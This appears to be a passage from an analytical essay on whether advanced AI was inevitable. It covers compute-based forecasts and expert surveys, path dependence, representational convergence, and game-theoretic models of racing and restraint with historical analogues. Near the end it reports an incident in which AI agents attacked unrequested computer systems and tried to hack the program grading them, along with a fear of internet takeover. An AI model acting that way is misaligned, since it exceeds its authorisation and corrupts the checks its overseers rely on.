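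His hardware forecast was wrong by a factor of about 2,000, but his forecast about conversation was still close. The delay formula helps explain this, because at fourfold growth a year, a factor of 2,000 is a delay of only five and a half years. Companies achieved that growth by spending far more than his forecast for a home computer assumed. Better methods also helped.

Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, has kept nearly the same forecast since 1999. *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI* (2009) gives his range for human-level AI as 2025 to 2028, with a 90% interval from 2018 to 2036. He based this on the expectation that computers capable of 10^18 FLOP per second would be common by 2020, but the fastest supercomputer that year, the billion-dollar Fugaku, reached less than half that speed. In 2011 he put the chance of human-level AI by 2028 at 50%. He also predicted that a simpler system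 would learn basic vision, hearing, movement and language within eight years. DeepMind's Gato came close in 2022, about three years late, but it could not process sound.

In September 2026 Legg was still "comfortable" with a 50% chance of success by 2028 and thought it premature to say that anyone had already succeeded, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. Inc. Russia reported that in November he raised his estimate of the chance of success before 2028 to 65%, after AI had helped prove the Riemann hypothesis and produced other scientific results.

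In surveys, experts have mostly given later dates. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2* lists a 2006 poll in which 82% of respondents thought human-level AI was more than 50 years away or would never come. In four surveys from around 2014, the typical date for a 50% chance of human-level AI fell between 2040 and 2050.

Katja Grace ran the most detailed surveys, in 2016 and 2022. The essayist Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, checked their predictions for 32 specific tasks. The 352 researchers surveyed in 2016 had predicted well up to 2023, with six predictions too early and six too late. The 2022 group predicted badly. Nine of the tasks had already been done or were done within months, eight of them earlier than the experts' 90% intervals allowed. Alexander suspects that people often name a number of years that sounds reasonable, whatever the current date is.

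His scores are now out of date, and the 2016 group's mathematics forecasts look worse than they did. Its median date for AI proving theorems worthy of the best journals was 2066, while the 2022 group's was 2037. The 2016 group also expected AI to take until 2051 to match the best students in the Putnam competition, an American university mathematics contest. In November 2025, DeepSeek reported a score of 118 out of 120 on a past Putnam exam. But the 2016 group had expected machines to fold laundry as well as the best humans by about 2021, and none could when Alexander wrote in 2023.

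On this record, the forecasters who relied on hardware have done better than Simon and probably better than most surveys. But there are only a few of them, and people remember the ones whose dates still look good. The mathematician I. J. Good also considered hardware requirements, and he wrote in 1965 that a machine smarter than any person would probably exist before 2000. Moravec, Kurzweil and Legg also got important hardware figures wrong, so their success is better evidence for expecting steady exponential growth than for any particular estimate of the brain's computing power.

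It is also unclear what would count as success. Legg's recent forecast is for "minimal AGI", which The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* describes as an agent that can do the mental tasks most people typically do. He expects AI capable of the full range of human thought three to six years after that, whereas his older forecasts were only for "roughly" human-level AI. In her survey, Grace asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the median answer was 2061. When she asked about every occupation instead, the median was 2138.

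Definitions that require a machine to match people in every ability also put the date very late in AI's development. According to a 2016 report for Open Philanthropy, a machine that reaches human level at the last occupation on a list will probably already be far better than people at many of the others. By late 2026, AI had proved theorems that no mathematician had been able to prove, while robots were still learning to pack car parts.

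## Whether AI had to take its present form

If history were rerun, thinking machines might appear in the same decade but be nothing like ChatGPT. AI in 2026 mostly means large neural networks, trained first on human text and run on chips that suit them. Some of these features may be unavoidable and others accidental.

### Replaying the tape

In *Wonderful Life* (1989), the biologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined rewinding the history of life to some early point and letting it run again. In a passage that Clancy quotes, he wrote that any replay would lead evolution down "a pathway radically different from the road actually taken". His main evidence was the Burgess Shale, a Canadian fossil bed about 500 million years old. Gould thought many of its animals belonged to groups that later died out, and that no observer at the time could have predicted which groups would survive.

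Simon Conway Morris, a Cambridge palaeontologist who had studied the same fossils, disagreed. In *Life's Solution* (2003) he collected cases in which separate lines of animals evolved the same trait, and argued that something like human intelligence was bound to evolve too. Barnett and colleagues use one of the standard cases, the camera eye, as a parallel for technology. Octopuses and vertebrates evolved it separately, and whether theirs count as the same eye depends on how much detail is compared. Both have a lens, an iris and a retina, but in vertebrates the nerve fibres run in front of the light-sensitive cells and leave a blind spot where they exit, while in octopuses they run behind and leave none.

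The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2010) argued that if inventions converge as animals do, a rerun of history should produce the same ones in much the same order. Clancy, who expects only the major paradigms to recur, gives reasons for and against such a repeat. New technologies often combine old ones, and 100 parts can form 2^100, or about 10^30, different sets. Inventors explore a tiny share of the possibilities, rather haphazardly, and whatever gets an early lead tends to keep it. On the other hand, most combinations may be useless, many routes lead to the same regularities of nature, and inventors can look ahead, which evolution can't. On Clancy's view, machines that learn from data look like a major paradigm and the transformer looks like a detail, but neural networks are harder to place.

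### How early leads last

The Pólya urn shows how chance can permanently settle an outcome. An urn holds one red ball and one black ball. A player repeatedly draws a ball at random and returns it with another of the same colour. The chance that the first two draws are both red is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. The chance of two blacks is also 1/3, which leaves 1/3 for one of each. Likewise, after any number of draws, every possible share of red, from almost none to almost all, is equally likely.

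In any one game, though, the share soon settles. Once the urn holds 1,000 balls, another draw moves the share by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The first draws matter most. If both are red, red has an 87.5% chance of ending up with the majority. If the urn starts with 100 balls of each colour, the first draws matter far less, and the final share of red will be between 43% and 57% about 95% of the time.

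In the 1980s the economist Brian Arthur built a model in which people choose between two technologies, A and B. Suppose half of them value A at 10 and B at 8, and the other half the reverse. Each earlier user adds 0.1 to a technology's value, because popular products attract cheaper parts and more people who can repair them. People arrive in random order, and at first each chooses the one they prefer. But if B ever gets 21 users ahead, even someone who prefers A will choose B, since 8 + 2.1 is more than 10, and so will everyone after that. One of the technologies is certain to get that far ahead eventually, after about 440 people on average, but nobody can tell in advance which.

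The economic historian Paul David gave the best-known example in 1985. The QWERTY keyboard dates from the 1870s, when neighbouring parts of a typewriter jammed if a typist used them in quick succession, and on David's account the layout helped to prevent this. Typists then learned QWERTY because offices had it, which gave offices a reason to keep buying it. August Dvorak patented a rival layout in 1936, and David cited US Navy experiments in which it was so much faster that it repaid the cost of retraining typists within ten days.

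Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, also economists, replied in 1990 that the Navy's experiments were badly controlled and that Dvorak seemed to have been involved in them. In a 1956 government test, typists who got extra practice on QWERTY improved more than those who switched to Dvorak. If QWERTY is about as good as its rival, it is not an example of a market stuck with a bad product. David defended the wider idea of path dependence in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’*. That idea concerns whether a process can escape its own history, which is a separate question from whether the result is wasteful. Likewise, AI's form could be an accident even if no other form would have worked better.

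### The hardware lottery

Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, applied this kind of reasoning to AI in 2020. Her essay *The Hardware Lottery* argues that a research idea can succeed because it suits the available chips and software, rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Neural network researchers waited decades for suitable chips, until they began using ones designed for video games.

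Suppose one method needs 10^22 FLOP to reach a certain result and another needs 10^23. If the first method's steps have to happen in order, it might use only 2% of a graphics chip's speed, while the second uses 40%. The second method then finishes in half the time, despite doing ten times the arithmetic. A researcher who compares the two on that chip will choose the second, and the next company to design a chip will design it to suit that method.

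Hooker reported that a new chip takes two to three years and tens of millions of dollars to develop. That is a serious obstacle for an unproven idea but a small one for a method that is obviously a thousand times better. The hardware lottery therefore probably decides the outcome more often when competing methods are similarly good than when one is far better.

### Different designs, similar results

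Many contests between network designs do turn out to be close. After 2020, transformers began to replace convolutional networks in computer vision, and many researchers believed that transformers made better use of large amounts of data. Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023), in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, tested this at Google DeepMind by training convolutional networks on about 4 billion labelled images. They then trained them further on ImageNet and compared them with published transformers, measuring computation in hours on one core of a TPU-v4, a Google AI chip:

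| Network | Type | Estimated core hours | Correct on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ | Convolutional | 110,000 | 90.3% |
| ViT-g/14 | Transformer | 120,000 | 90.2% |
| SoViT-400m/14 | Transformer | 130,000 | 90.3% |
| ViT-G/14 | Transformer | 280,000 | 90.45% |

Smith and colleagues conclude that computation and data matter most, as long as the design is sensible. They also mention that they optimised their networks for this chip and that the networks perform worse on others, a small-scale example of the hardware lottery.

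Closely related language models show a similar pattern. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) compares five variants of a small model at equal computation. At the largest budget listed, their losses range from 2.961 to 3.003, a difference of 1.4%. This difference is not trivial, because the plain model improved by only 0.107 between the middle budget and the largest, and the best variant's lead is about two fifths of that.

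Less closely related designs can differ much more. Gundlach and colleagues found that the LSTM, the older recurrent design that led language modelling in 2016, needed about 8 times as much computation as a modern transformer to reach a fairly easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. By contrast, undoing the main changes to the transformer since 2017 hardly altered how fast it improved with scale. Design can therefore matter a great deal, and the claim that any sensible network will do is true only if it excludes the LSTM.

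Mamba, a newer recurrent design that Albert Gu and Tri Dao published in 2023, compresses everything it has read into a memory of fixed size, as an LSTM does, but can be trained efficiently on parallel chips. *Benchmarking the Computational and Representational Efficiency of State Space Models against Transformers* (2026) cites tests in which a Mamba model with 3 billion parameters matched transformers twice its size. Language models might have been built on something like Mamba if the transformer had not been invented. But Gu and Dao designed Mamba to compete with the transformer, so it does not show how soon anyone would have found such a design otherwise.

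Models with equal scores can also work differently. *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models* (2025) found substantive differences in how the two types of model retrieve information from their input. If researchers had settled on another kind of network, their models might have had much the same overall ability but different weaknesses.

### What networks learn

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung and colleagues made the bolder claim that networks trained in different ways are converging on the same internal picture of the world. A network turns each input into a list of numbers, called its representation, and similar inputs get similar lists. To compare two networks, Huh and colleagues took each item in a collection and found the ten items closest to it in each network. If the two sets of ten share three items, the score for the original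 item is 0.3.

Among 78 vision models, those that did well on a wide range of tasks agreed with each other more than weak ones did. Huh and colleagues then compared vision models with language models, using 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. Better language models agreed more with vision models, although most of the models had never been trained on pictures and text together. But the agreement score reached only 0.16, where 1 is perfect and chance would give about 0.01.

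They explain the convergence partly with a calculation about which things occur together:

similarity of a and b = ln(P(a and b together) ÷ (P(a) × P(b)))

If a beach appears in 10% of scenes, the sea in 10%, and both in 5%, the ratio is 0.05 ÷ 0.01 = 5, and the similarity is ln 5 = 1.61. Some training methods make the closeness of two things in a network's representation match this number, up to a constant. A network trained only on photographs and one trained only on descriptions would then arrive at the same value, provided that every thing has exactly one image and one description. Huh and colleagues admit that the real world does not meet this condition, since no picture shows what "I believe in the freedom of speech" means.

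Several groups tested the measurements in 2026. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures. Large networks could still get high scores on some measures, because they represent each item with a longer list of numbers and have more layers to search for the best match. When the researchers corrected for this, the correlation between a language model's ability and its agreement with vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on a measure that compares all the items at once, but stayed near 0.85 on the nearest-neighbour measure. They conclude that networks agree on which things are close together but not on the distances between them.

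Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) also questioned the nearest-neighbour result in *Back into Plato's Cave*. In a collection of 1,024 pictures, a car's closest match may be the only other car, so any two models will agree. In a collection of millions, a vision model may choose a car in the same pose, while a language model chooses a caption about the same make. When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection to 15 million, the score fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Models of the same kind kept agreeing with each other as the collection grew. Vision and language models seem to share broad categories but not finer detail.

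These criticisms are themselves disputed. You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, joined all the items into a single network of shortest links and found that the networks from better models shared more links, even across the whole collection. But Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, found that about 88% of the shared links joined an item to its nearest neighbour, so this test mostly repeats the earlier one. They also found that the collapse at 15 million items comes at least partly from keeping the number of neighbours at ten while the collection grows. When they compared fixed layers instead of the best-matching ones, the wider convergence remained after correction, and they consider it an open question.

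*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that settling the question requires first defining what counts as the same representation. Almost any two models match on a small sample if the definition is loose enough, but models of different sizes generally can't match at all under a strict one. Gould and Conway Morris had the same difficulty deciding what counts as the same kind of eye.

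The evidence suggests that replacing one type of neural network with another would probably not have changed the broad categories that the models learned. It supports much weaker conclusions about other kinds of machines, since every model tested was a neural network, and people had chosen what to photograph and what to write. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) notes that researchers have hardly studied convergence in models that predict the results of actions.

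### Other kinds of machine

Symbolic AI had the best chance of becoming the main alternative, because it received most of the field's funding for decades. In 1984 Douglas Lenat started Cyc, a project to write out common sense by hand as logical rules. After nearly 40 years it had millions of rules but nothing like the general ability of a language model. A longer lead would probably not have saved this approach, because people had to write each new rule, while a learning system improves as computing gets cheaper. Symbolic methods are still used in the programs that check AI-written proofs, which apply explicit logical rules, so both traditions contributed to the mathematical successes of 2026.

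Brain emulation is less likely to have come first. By the time anyone had a map of a whole human brain and a computer fast enough to run it, researchers would have had many years to try simpler learning programs on similar computers.

Brain-like chips have been a closer rival. In 2014 IBM presented TrueNorth, a chip with a million artificial neurons that exchange brief pulses and use only about 70 milliwatts, far less than a light bulb. Intel's Hala Point system of 2024 had 1.15 billion such neurons. These chips save energy because a neuron does almost nothing until a pulse arrives. But pulses are all-or-none, which makes backpropagation awkward, and most AI software is written for graphics chips. If electricity had been very expensive, or if video game sales had never funded graphics chips, more researchers might have looked for training methods that suit pulses, though nobody knows whether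 good ones exist.

Agents trained without human text came close to being the main line of research. DeepMind made its name with programs that learned to play games, and OpenAI also worked heavily on games in its early years. OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in 2019, had practised for the equivalent of 45,000 years by playing against itself, but it could only play Dota 2. Language models overtook such agents because a model learns about many subjects at once by predicting text, an advantage that would exist in any history with a large store of text. Today's AI gets its humanlike character from that text, so AI seems much less likely to have become humanlike in a history without it.

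### Tools or replacements

Barnett and colleagues say that people can't choose what form future AI takes. They call the decision between tools that help workers and agents that replace them a "false choice". In their example, a person with a vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, while a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms with nobody present. They accept that AI will mostly assist people at first, but expect agents that replace workers to become more common eventually because they are more useful.

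The example is better evidence for the final outcome than for a fixed path to it. People have had electric vacuum cleaners for more than a century, but robots that can tidy a whole room are still rare. A tool can therefore dominate for several generations while its replacement remains too difficult or expensive, and that delay matters a great deal to anyone who cleans for a living.

Drago (2025), in *Technocalvinism*, replies that people can steer which technologies come first. He co-founded Workshop Labs, which is building AI that serves individual users, so he has a business interest in his answer too. He doubts that a lack of draft animals explains why people in Mexico used wheels only for toys. He notes that they could have used wheelbarrows, and that the Incas had llamas but still loaded goods on the animals' backs. This is a good objection to the idea that societies always adopt the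 most efficient method, though the llama example is weaker because Inca roads had long flights of steps, where a cart would have been useless. Neither example shows people steering technology, since there is no sign that anyone in Mexico or Peru considered carts and decided against them.

Drago's best example is renewable energy. Governments subsidised solar power long before it could compete with coal, because they wanted a cleaner substitute. The price of solar panels has fallen by roughly 20% with each doubling of the number made, so ten doublings cut it by almost 90% (0.8^10 = 0.107). Drago hopes that AI tools for workers will improve in the same way, since they have more potential customers than systems that replace workers, and their makers can learn faster from them.

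But making solar panels cheaper doesn't make coal cheaper, whereas a better AI assistant may need little further development to replace the worker it helps. The same language model can suggest a line of code to a programmer or write the whole program alone, so money spent on developing assistants also helps develop replacements. Drago also relied on the agents of 2025 being unreliable. A year later, agents could often finish a day's programming work.

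His proposal for powerful narrow systems partly avoids this problem. He cites DeepMind's program AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins extremely well but can't do an office job. However, few jobs come with data like AlphaFold's. It learned from about 170,000 protein structures that biologists had worked out over half a century, and its designers could score every prediction against a known answer.

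Drago also mentions the Apollo programme, which put people on the Moon well before any market would have paid for it. Apollo shows that a determined government can make a technology arrive sooner, but also how much continued support such a technology needs. After 1972, nobody walked on the Moon for more than 50 years.

Drago's other examples come from AI. Google published the transformer when it could have kept it secret, donors pledged $1 billion to OpenAI as a nonprofit, and OpenAI released ChatGPT although many of its staff expected little from it. Drago thinks such choices brought general AI decades closer. That looks too long for the transformer alone, since the estimated delay without it ranges from about one year to 17. But the choices did affect who had the technology and which product people saw first. OpenAI could have made something other than a public chatbot from a language model.

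Other critics of Mechanize argue that a few people at a few moments have far more influence than everyone else. They cite Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of American missiles to be false and did not report it as an attack. Petrov may have prevented a nuclear war, but he did not change what kind of weapons either country built. The critics also point out that Chinese printers had movable type centuries before Gutenberg, but that it had much less effect there because Chinese uses thousands of characters. That is good evidence that a technology's effects depend on its surroundings, but not that a few people can control those effects, since no small group chose the Chinese script to slow down printing.

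People can control which form a technology takes only if they see the alternatives while the choice is still open. Drago argues that it is still open for AI, because workers still earn wages and can pay for tools that keep them competitive. If many of them lose their jobs first, the market for such tools will shrink, and AI that replaces workers could gain the kind of lead that determines which technology wins in Arthur's model. Drago's argument is plausible if tools and replacements develop as separate technologies, but if both keep coming from the same models, buying more tools may only speed up replacement.

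## Whether societies could have declined to build it

Societies could have gone further than steering AI towards tools and refused to build thinking machines at all. The final premise of the ingredients argument is that such a refusal can't last, because somebody will always adopt a technology whose advantages are large, quick and impossible to get any other way. The adopters grow richer or win wars, and everyone else has to copy them or fall behind. Barnett and colleagues apply this to countries, and expect any that does without advanced AI to drop far behind the rest.

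### Selection by competition

The political scientist Allan Dafoe described a mechanism for this in his 2015 paper *On Technological Determinism*, and called it military–economic adaptationism. Some uses of technology bring a society more power or wealth than others. Military and economic competition favours the societies that adopt those uses, which conquer their rivals, outgrow them or frighten them into imitation. This can happen even if nobody likes the result. For example, a king who thinks factories are ugly and cruel may still build them if a neighbouring country is using its factories to make guns.

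Dafoe does not think this holds everywhere. In his account, it depends most on the scale of analysis. A ten-year study of one company will show people arguing and making choices, many of which competition will override at the scale of continents and centuries. The mechanism also requires that falling behind is harmful, that the technology helps in the competition, and that enough time passes for the difference to matter.

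Japan met these conditions at some times and not at others. Japanese armies used guns in large numbers in the civil wars of the sixteenth century. The Tokugawa shoguns then ruled a peaceful and mostly closed country. They kept gunmaking under tight control, and Japanese guns hardly improved for more than two centuries. In 1853 the United States sent warships and demanded that Japan open its ports. Twenty years later Japan had conscription and was building a modern army.

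Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, looked for the same effect in two centuries of data. They found that countries adopted new technology faster when power was spread among many states than when a few dominated, and they attribute this to leaders' fear of attack or coercion. If they are right, the same invention would spread more slowly when leaders felt less threatened.

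This kind of selection better explains why a working technology spreads than why anyone first builds it. No country lost a war or a market in 1990 because it lacked a language model. The first builder must spend money before any advantage exists, so competition can drive invention only if people expect the advantage.

### A game with two builders

Suppose two rivals, which could be companies or countries, each decide whether to build a powerful AI system. Building alone is worth V. If both hold back, each gets R. Building brings a disaster that costs D, with probability p. A party whose rival holds back will do the same if

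V − pD < R, or equivalently p > (V − R) ÷ D

With V = 10, R = 4 and D = 20, the threshold is (10 − 4) ÷ 20 = 0.3. If p is 0.2, building alone is worth 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 6, which is more than R, so either party would gain by breaking an agreement. If p is 0.4, building alone is worth 2, which is less than R, so restraint is stable.

"Stable" means only that neither party wants to break an agreement the other is keeping. Whether they reach one depends on what happens when a rival builds. Suppose that falling behind costs 5, that two builders share the prize of 10 equally, and that a disaster hurts both parties whoever causes it. If two builders run separate risks of 0.4, the chance of a disaster is 1 − 0.6² = 0.64, and the expected damage is 12.8. One party's results are then:

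| | The other holds back | The other builds |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | −5 − 8 = −13 |
| Build | 10 − 8 = 2 | 5 − 12.8 = −7.8 |

A party that expects its rival to build should build too, although both would then get −7.8 instead of the 4 they would get if both held back. With these numbers, a party should hold back only if it is at least 72% sure that its rival will too. Greater danger does not end a race that has already started, because at every value of p, a party does better by building if its rival is building.

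That last result depends on how much a party gains by joining the race. Here it gains 10, because it wins 5 instead of losing 5, while its own project adds only 4.8 to the expected damage. If it gained less than 4.8, perhaps because it was too far behind to win much, it would do better to stay out.

Katja Grace, who ran the surveys of AI researchers, argued in her 2022 essay *Let's think about slowing down AI* that people are too quick to call AI an arms race. If the winner is likely to die along with everyone else, winning is not worth much. In this game, being the only builder has a negative payoff once p passes 0.5. But this deters only a party that believes p is that high, and people who work on AI disagree enormously about it.

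Each party acts on its own estimate of p, so the most optimistic one can decide the outcome for everybody. If one rival puts p at 0.4 and the other at 0.1, building alone looks worth 2 to the first and 8 to the second, so the second will build. This becomes more likely as the number of potential builders grows. If ten companies each have an independent 20% chance of putting p below 0.3, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%. Companies also have less reason to hold back if others would share the harm from a disaster. One that expects to bear only half the harm will hold back only if p is above 0.6.

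Verification can make up for a lack of agreement about the danger. Suppose inspectors have a probability c of finding a secret project in time to stop it, and that a party caught cheating gets nothing. Cheating is then worth (1 − c)(V − pD). At p = 0.1, this is less than 4 when c is above 0.5. Even if both parties thought AI completely safe, a 60% chance of detection would just remove the gain from cheating. Inspections also help an agreement to start, since they make each party more confident that the other will keep to it.

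### Technologies that people held back

Barnett and colleagues discuss several technologies that governments tried to restrict, and argue that a fair test of whether societies can decline a technology must involve one with no substitute. Nuclear power doesn't meet that condition, because American utilities could burn coal and gas during the roughly thirty years after 1978 when they ordered no new reactors. France chose nuclear power for most of its electricity but did not gain a large lead over the United States.

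Barnett and colleagues prefer the example of nuclear weapons, which are vastly more powerful than any alternative and which many countries built despite efforts to stop them. But the bomb spread less than President Kennedy feared in 1963, when he thought 15 to 25 countries might have it in the 1970s. Nine have it now. Sweden gave up its programme, and South Africa dismantled the six bombs it had made. Many other countries relied on American protection, which was a kind of substitute for having their own weapons. Diplomacy and inspections did much to limit how many countries have the bomb, but they came too late to prevent it from being built.

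Garrison Lovely, a journalist who writes the newsletter Obsolete, argued in the *Guardian* in 2025 that no technology is inevitable, because technology comes from deliberate human choices and people have changed the forces behind those choices before. He cites the atomic bomb as evidence. The United States built it partly in the mistaken belief that Germany was ahead, and Lovely quotes the historian Philip Zelikow, who is unsure when or even whether anyone would have built it otherwise. Zelikow's doubt about the date seems right, since few governments would have spent $2 billion on an unproven weapon in peacetime. It is harder to believe that nobody would ever have built one, because scientists had published the discovery of nuclear fission in 1939, and within a few years Britain, Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union were all studying its military use.

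Biological weapons show what happens to an agreement without inspections. President Nixon ended the American programme in 1969, and in 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that banned such weapons but set up no way to check compliance. The Soviet Union then secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. The game predicts this kind of cheating when c is close to zero. But the United States kept to its decision for decades without losing its military position, because it had nuclear weapons and because germs are slow, hard to aim and dangerous to the side that uses them.

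Nobody is known to have cloned a human being, although scientists cloned a sheep in 1996 and Chinese researchers reported cloned monkeys in 2018. Barnett and colleagues accept this as a counterexample but reply that cloning would take many decades, if not centuries, to give a country a competitive advantage. One generation of restraint is therefore weak evidence about whether societies would decline a technology that brings benefits quickly.

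Both replies are reasonable, but together they protect the theory from most evidence, because it no longer applies to technologies that have substitutes or whose benefits arrive slowly. That leaves only technologies with quick, overwhelming and irreplaceable advantages, and nuclear weapons may be the only clear example. Early AI probably did not qualify. It would have been fairly easy to give up, since a government that banned neural networks in 2012 would have lost only some improvement in photo sorting. The theory fits the modest systems that had to come first much less well than the powerful AI that Barnett and colleagues forecast.

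Grace and AI Impacts, the research group she co-founded, have collected cases in which people slowed or abandoned valuable technologies. One is a vaccine against group A streptococcus, a bacterium that kills about half a million people a year. American regulators barred human trials from the 1970s until the 2000s, and no other country produced a vaccine in the meantime. This is a better counterexample than nuclear power, because other treatments did not prevent those deaths. But a vaccine gives a country little advantage over its rivals, so Dafoe's mechanism put little pressure on countries to develop one.

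Another of Grace's cases, which Lovely also cites, is recombinant DNA, the joining of genes from different organisms. In 1974 leading biologists asked colleagues worldwide to stop certain experiments until they understood the risks, and researchers largely complied. They met at Asilomar in California the next year to agree on precautions, and American government guidelines followed in 1976. The field then grew into a large industry. The pause worked partly because it was short, few laboratories were involved, and nobody was yet making money from the work.

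Supersonic airliners failed mostly for commercial reasons, although their history can look like a case of societies refusing a technology. Congress stopped paying for Boeing's design in 1971, and the United States banned supersonic passenger flights over land in 1973. Britain and France continued with Concorde, but airlines flew only 14 of them, and the plane burned so much fuel per passenger that few people could afford a ticket. The American ban probably hurt an already weak business. It was also reversible, and in June 2025 President Trump ordered regulators to lift it.

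The attempt to restrict strong encryption failed fastest. In the early 1990s the American government classed such software as a munition and promoted the Clipper Chip, which would have given officials a way to read encrypted messages. Barnett and colleagues note that these efforts collapsed within five years. They also mention prosecutions, but in the best-known case, against Phil Zimmermann, who wrote the encryption program PGP, investigators dropped the case in 1996 without charging him. The program was short enough to print, and MIT Press published its code as a book. Americans could legally send the book abroad, where people scanned the pages and rebuilt the software.

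### Delay and permanent refusal

Most of these cases are delays, which are compatible with Barnett and colleagues' position. One of their examples is Britain's old ban on exporting industrial machinery. Smugglers took the designs abroad, and factories appeared in the rest of Europe and in America anyway.

Permanent refusal is much harder than a long delay because it has to succeed every year, indefinitely. If a worldwide ban has a 2% chance of breaking down each year, it has a 36% chance of lasting 50 years (0.98^50) but only a 2% chance of lasting 200. For an even chance of lasting 1,000 years, the annual risk would have to stay below about 0.07%. No treaty has been shown to be anywhere near that reliable, though none has existed for 1,000 years.

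A delay can still be worthwhile, because it gives researchers time to make a system safer and gives people who would lose their jobs time to prepare. It could also change which country or company builds the system.

Nobody stopped AI before the 2020s, but this is weak evidence that nobody could have, because hardly anyone tried. Governments cut funding in the 1970s and 1980s because they were disappointed with the results, and they would have paid for machines that worked. Italy blocked ChatGPT for about a month in 2023, but over privacy. Still, people had little reason to stop AI while it was too weak to frighten them, and by the time it did, companies were earning billions from it.

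### What makes AI easier or harder to restrain

Training the most powerful models takes a great deal of equipment, which is easier to control than an idea. The leading chips depend so heavily on TSMC and ASML that a few governments could limit the supply. The largest data centres use as much electricity as a city, and satellites can photograph them. In these respects AI resembles nuclear weapons, which require large, conspicuous plants to enrich uranium or produce plutonium. Anthropic calls computing power the most important ingredient of the most advanced AI models and says democracies hold a substantial lead in it.

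So far the United States has used this control to stay ahead of China. It began restricting exports of advanced AI chips in 2022. In November 2026 the law firm Morrison Foerster explained that a new rule also requires licences for such chips in data centres anywhere in the world that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Such rules slow China but leave the United States free to build. They also give China a strong reason to make its own chips, and if China succeeds, the United States will lose this control. But methods of tracking chips could later help to verify an agreement that bound both countries.

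A trained model is more like encryption software. Anyone who has its weights can copy them for almost nothing, and companies have already published the weights of many capable models. A competitor can also ask a model a large number of questions and train another model on the answers, which is called distillation. According to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), American security agencies accused Chinese developers in September of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to distill American models. China's Commerce Ministry called the accusation groundless and said that many AI companies use distillation.

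Falling costs weaken every restriction over time. If performance per dollar grows by 49% a year and better methods halve the required computation every eight months, the cost of reaching a given result falls by a factor of about 4.2 a year (1.49 × 2.83). A training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $750,000 in five years, which many universities could afford. If a ban also stopped progress in methods and only chips got cheaper, the same run would still cost about $136 million, which only large companies and governments could afford.

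A ban on large training runs would therefore last much longer if it also slowed research on methods. It might slow that research somewhat by ruling out expensive experiments. But researchers have already published the transformer, backpropagation and the scaling laws, and nobody can unpublish them.

Local opposition can block individual data centres. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten American states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres, by CNBC's count, and sided against the industry in nearly all of them, Political Wire reported. Opponents mostly complained about electricity bills, water and air pollution. A company that one town turns away can build in another town or country, so these votes mostly move data centres rather than prevent them, though enough such votes could make computing more expensive.

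### Calls for a slowdown in 2025 and 2026

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly everything. Geoffrey Hinton and more than 100,000 others signed it. They were asking for a delay of unknown length rather than a permanent refusal, because the ban would end once scientists broadly agreed that such systems could be built safely and the public strongly supported building them.

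In January 2026 Amodei thought even that was out of reach. He argued that nobody could enforce a slowdown on authoritarian countries, and that AI had too much economic and military value for them to stop voluntarily. The most he could imagine was denying them chips for a few years, so that democracies could use part of their lead to build AI more carefully. Zvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, complained that Amodei had in effect committed himself to racing by declaring that others would go ahead regardless. The game supports part of this complaint, since a party that is sure its rival will build has a strong reason to build too.

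In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors.

By September Amodei had changed his mind about slowing down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. The first is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second is an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that graded their work. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet.

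Amodei proposed three steps. Each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. In terms of the game, Amodei had raised his estimate of p and was offering to raise c. He argued that a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. He wrote that an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk.

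Other company heads supported him. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to admit independent evaluators too, while Elon Musk wrote only "Dario is right." It also reports that Anthropic had confidentially filed draft papers to sell shares to the public. A slowdown that binds everyone would suit the companies already in front, so their support is weaker evidence of sacrifice than it may seem. But it counts against the idea that no builder would ever accept a limit.

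Both governments were hostile. KPBS reports that Trump called the efforts to slow AI part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, accused Amodei of fearmongering, and the state-run *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook" because it also asked for continued limits on chip sales to China. Alberto concluded in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that a slowdown probably wouldn't happen, since the companies wanted it but the more powerful governments did not.

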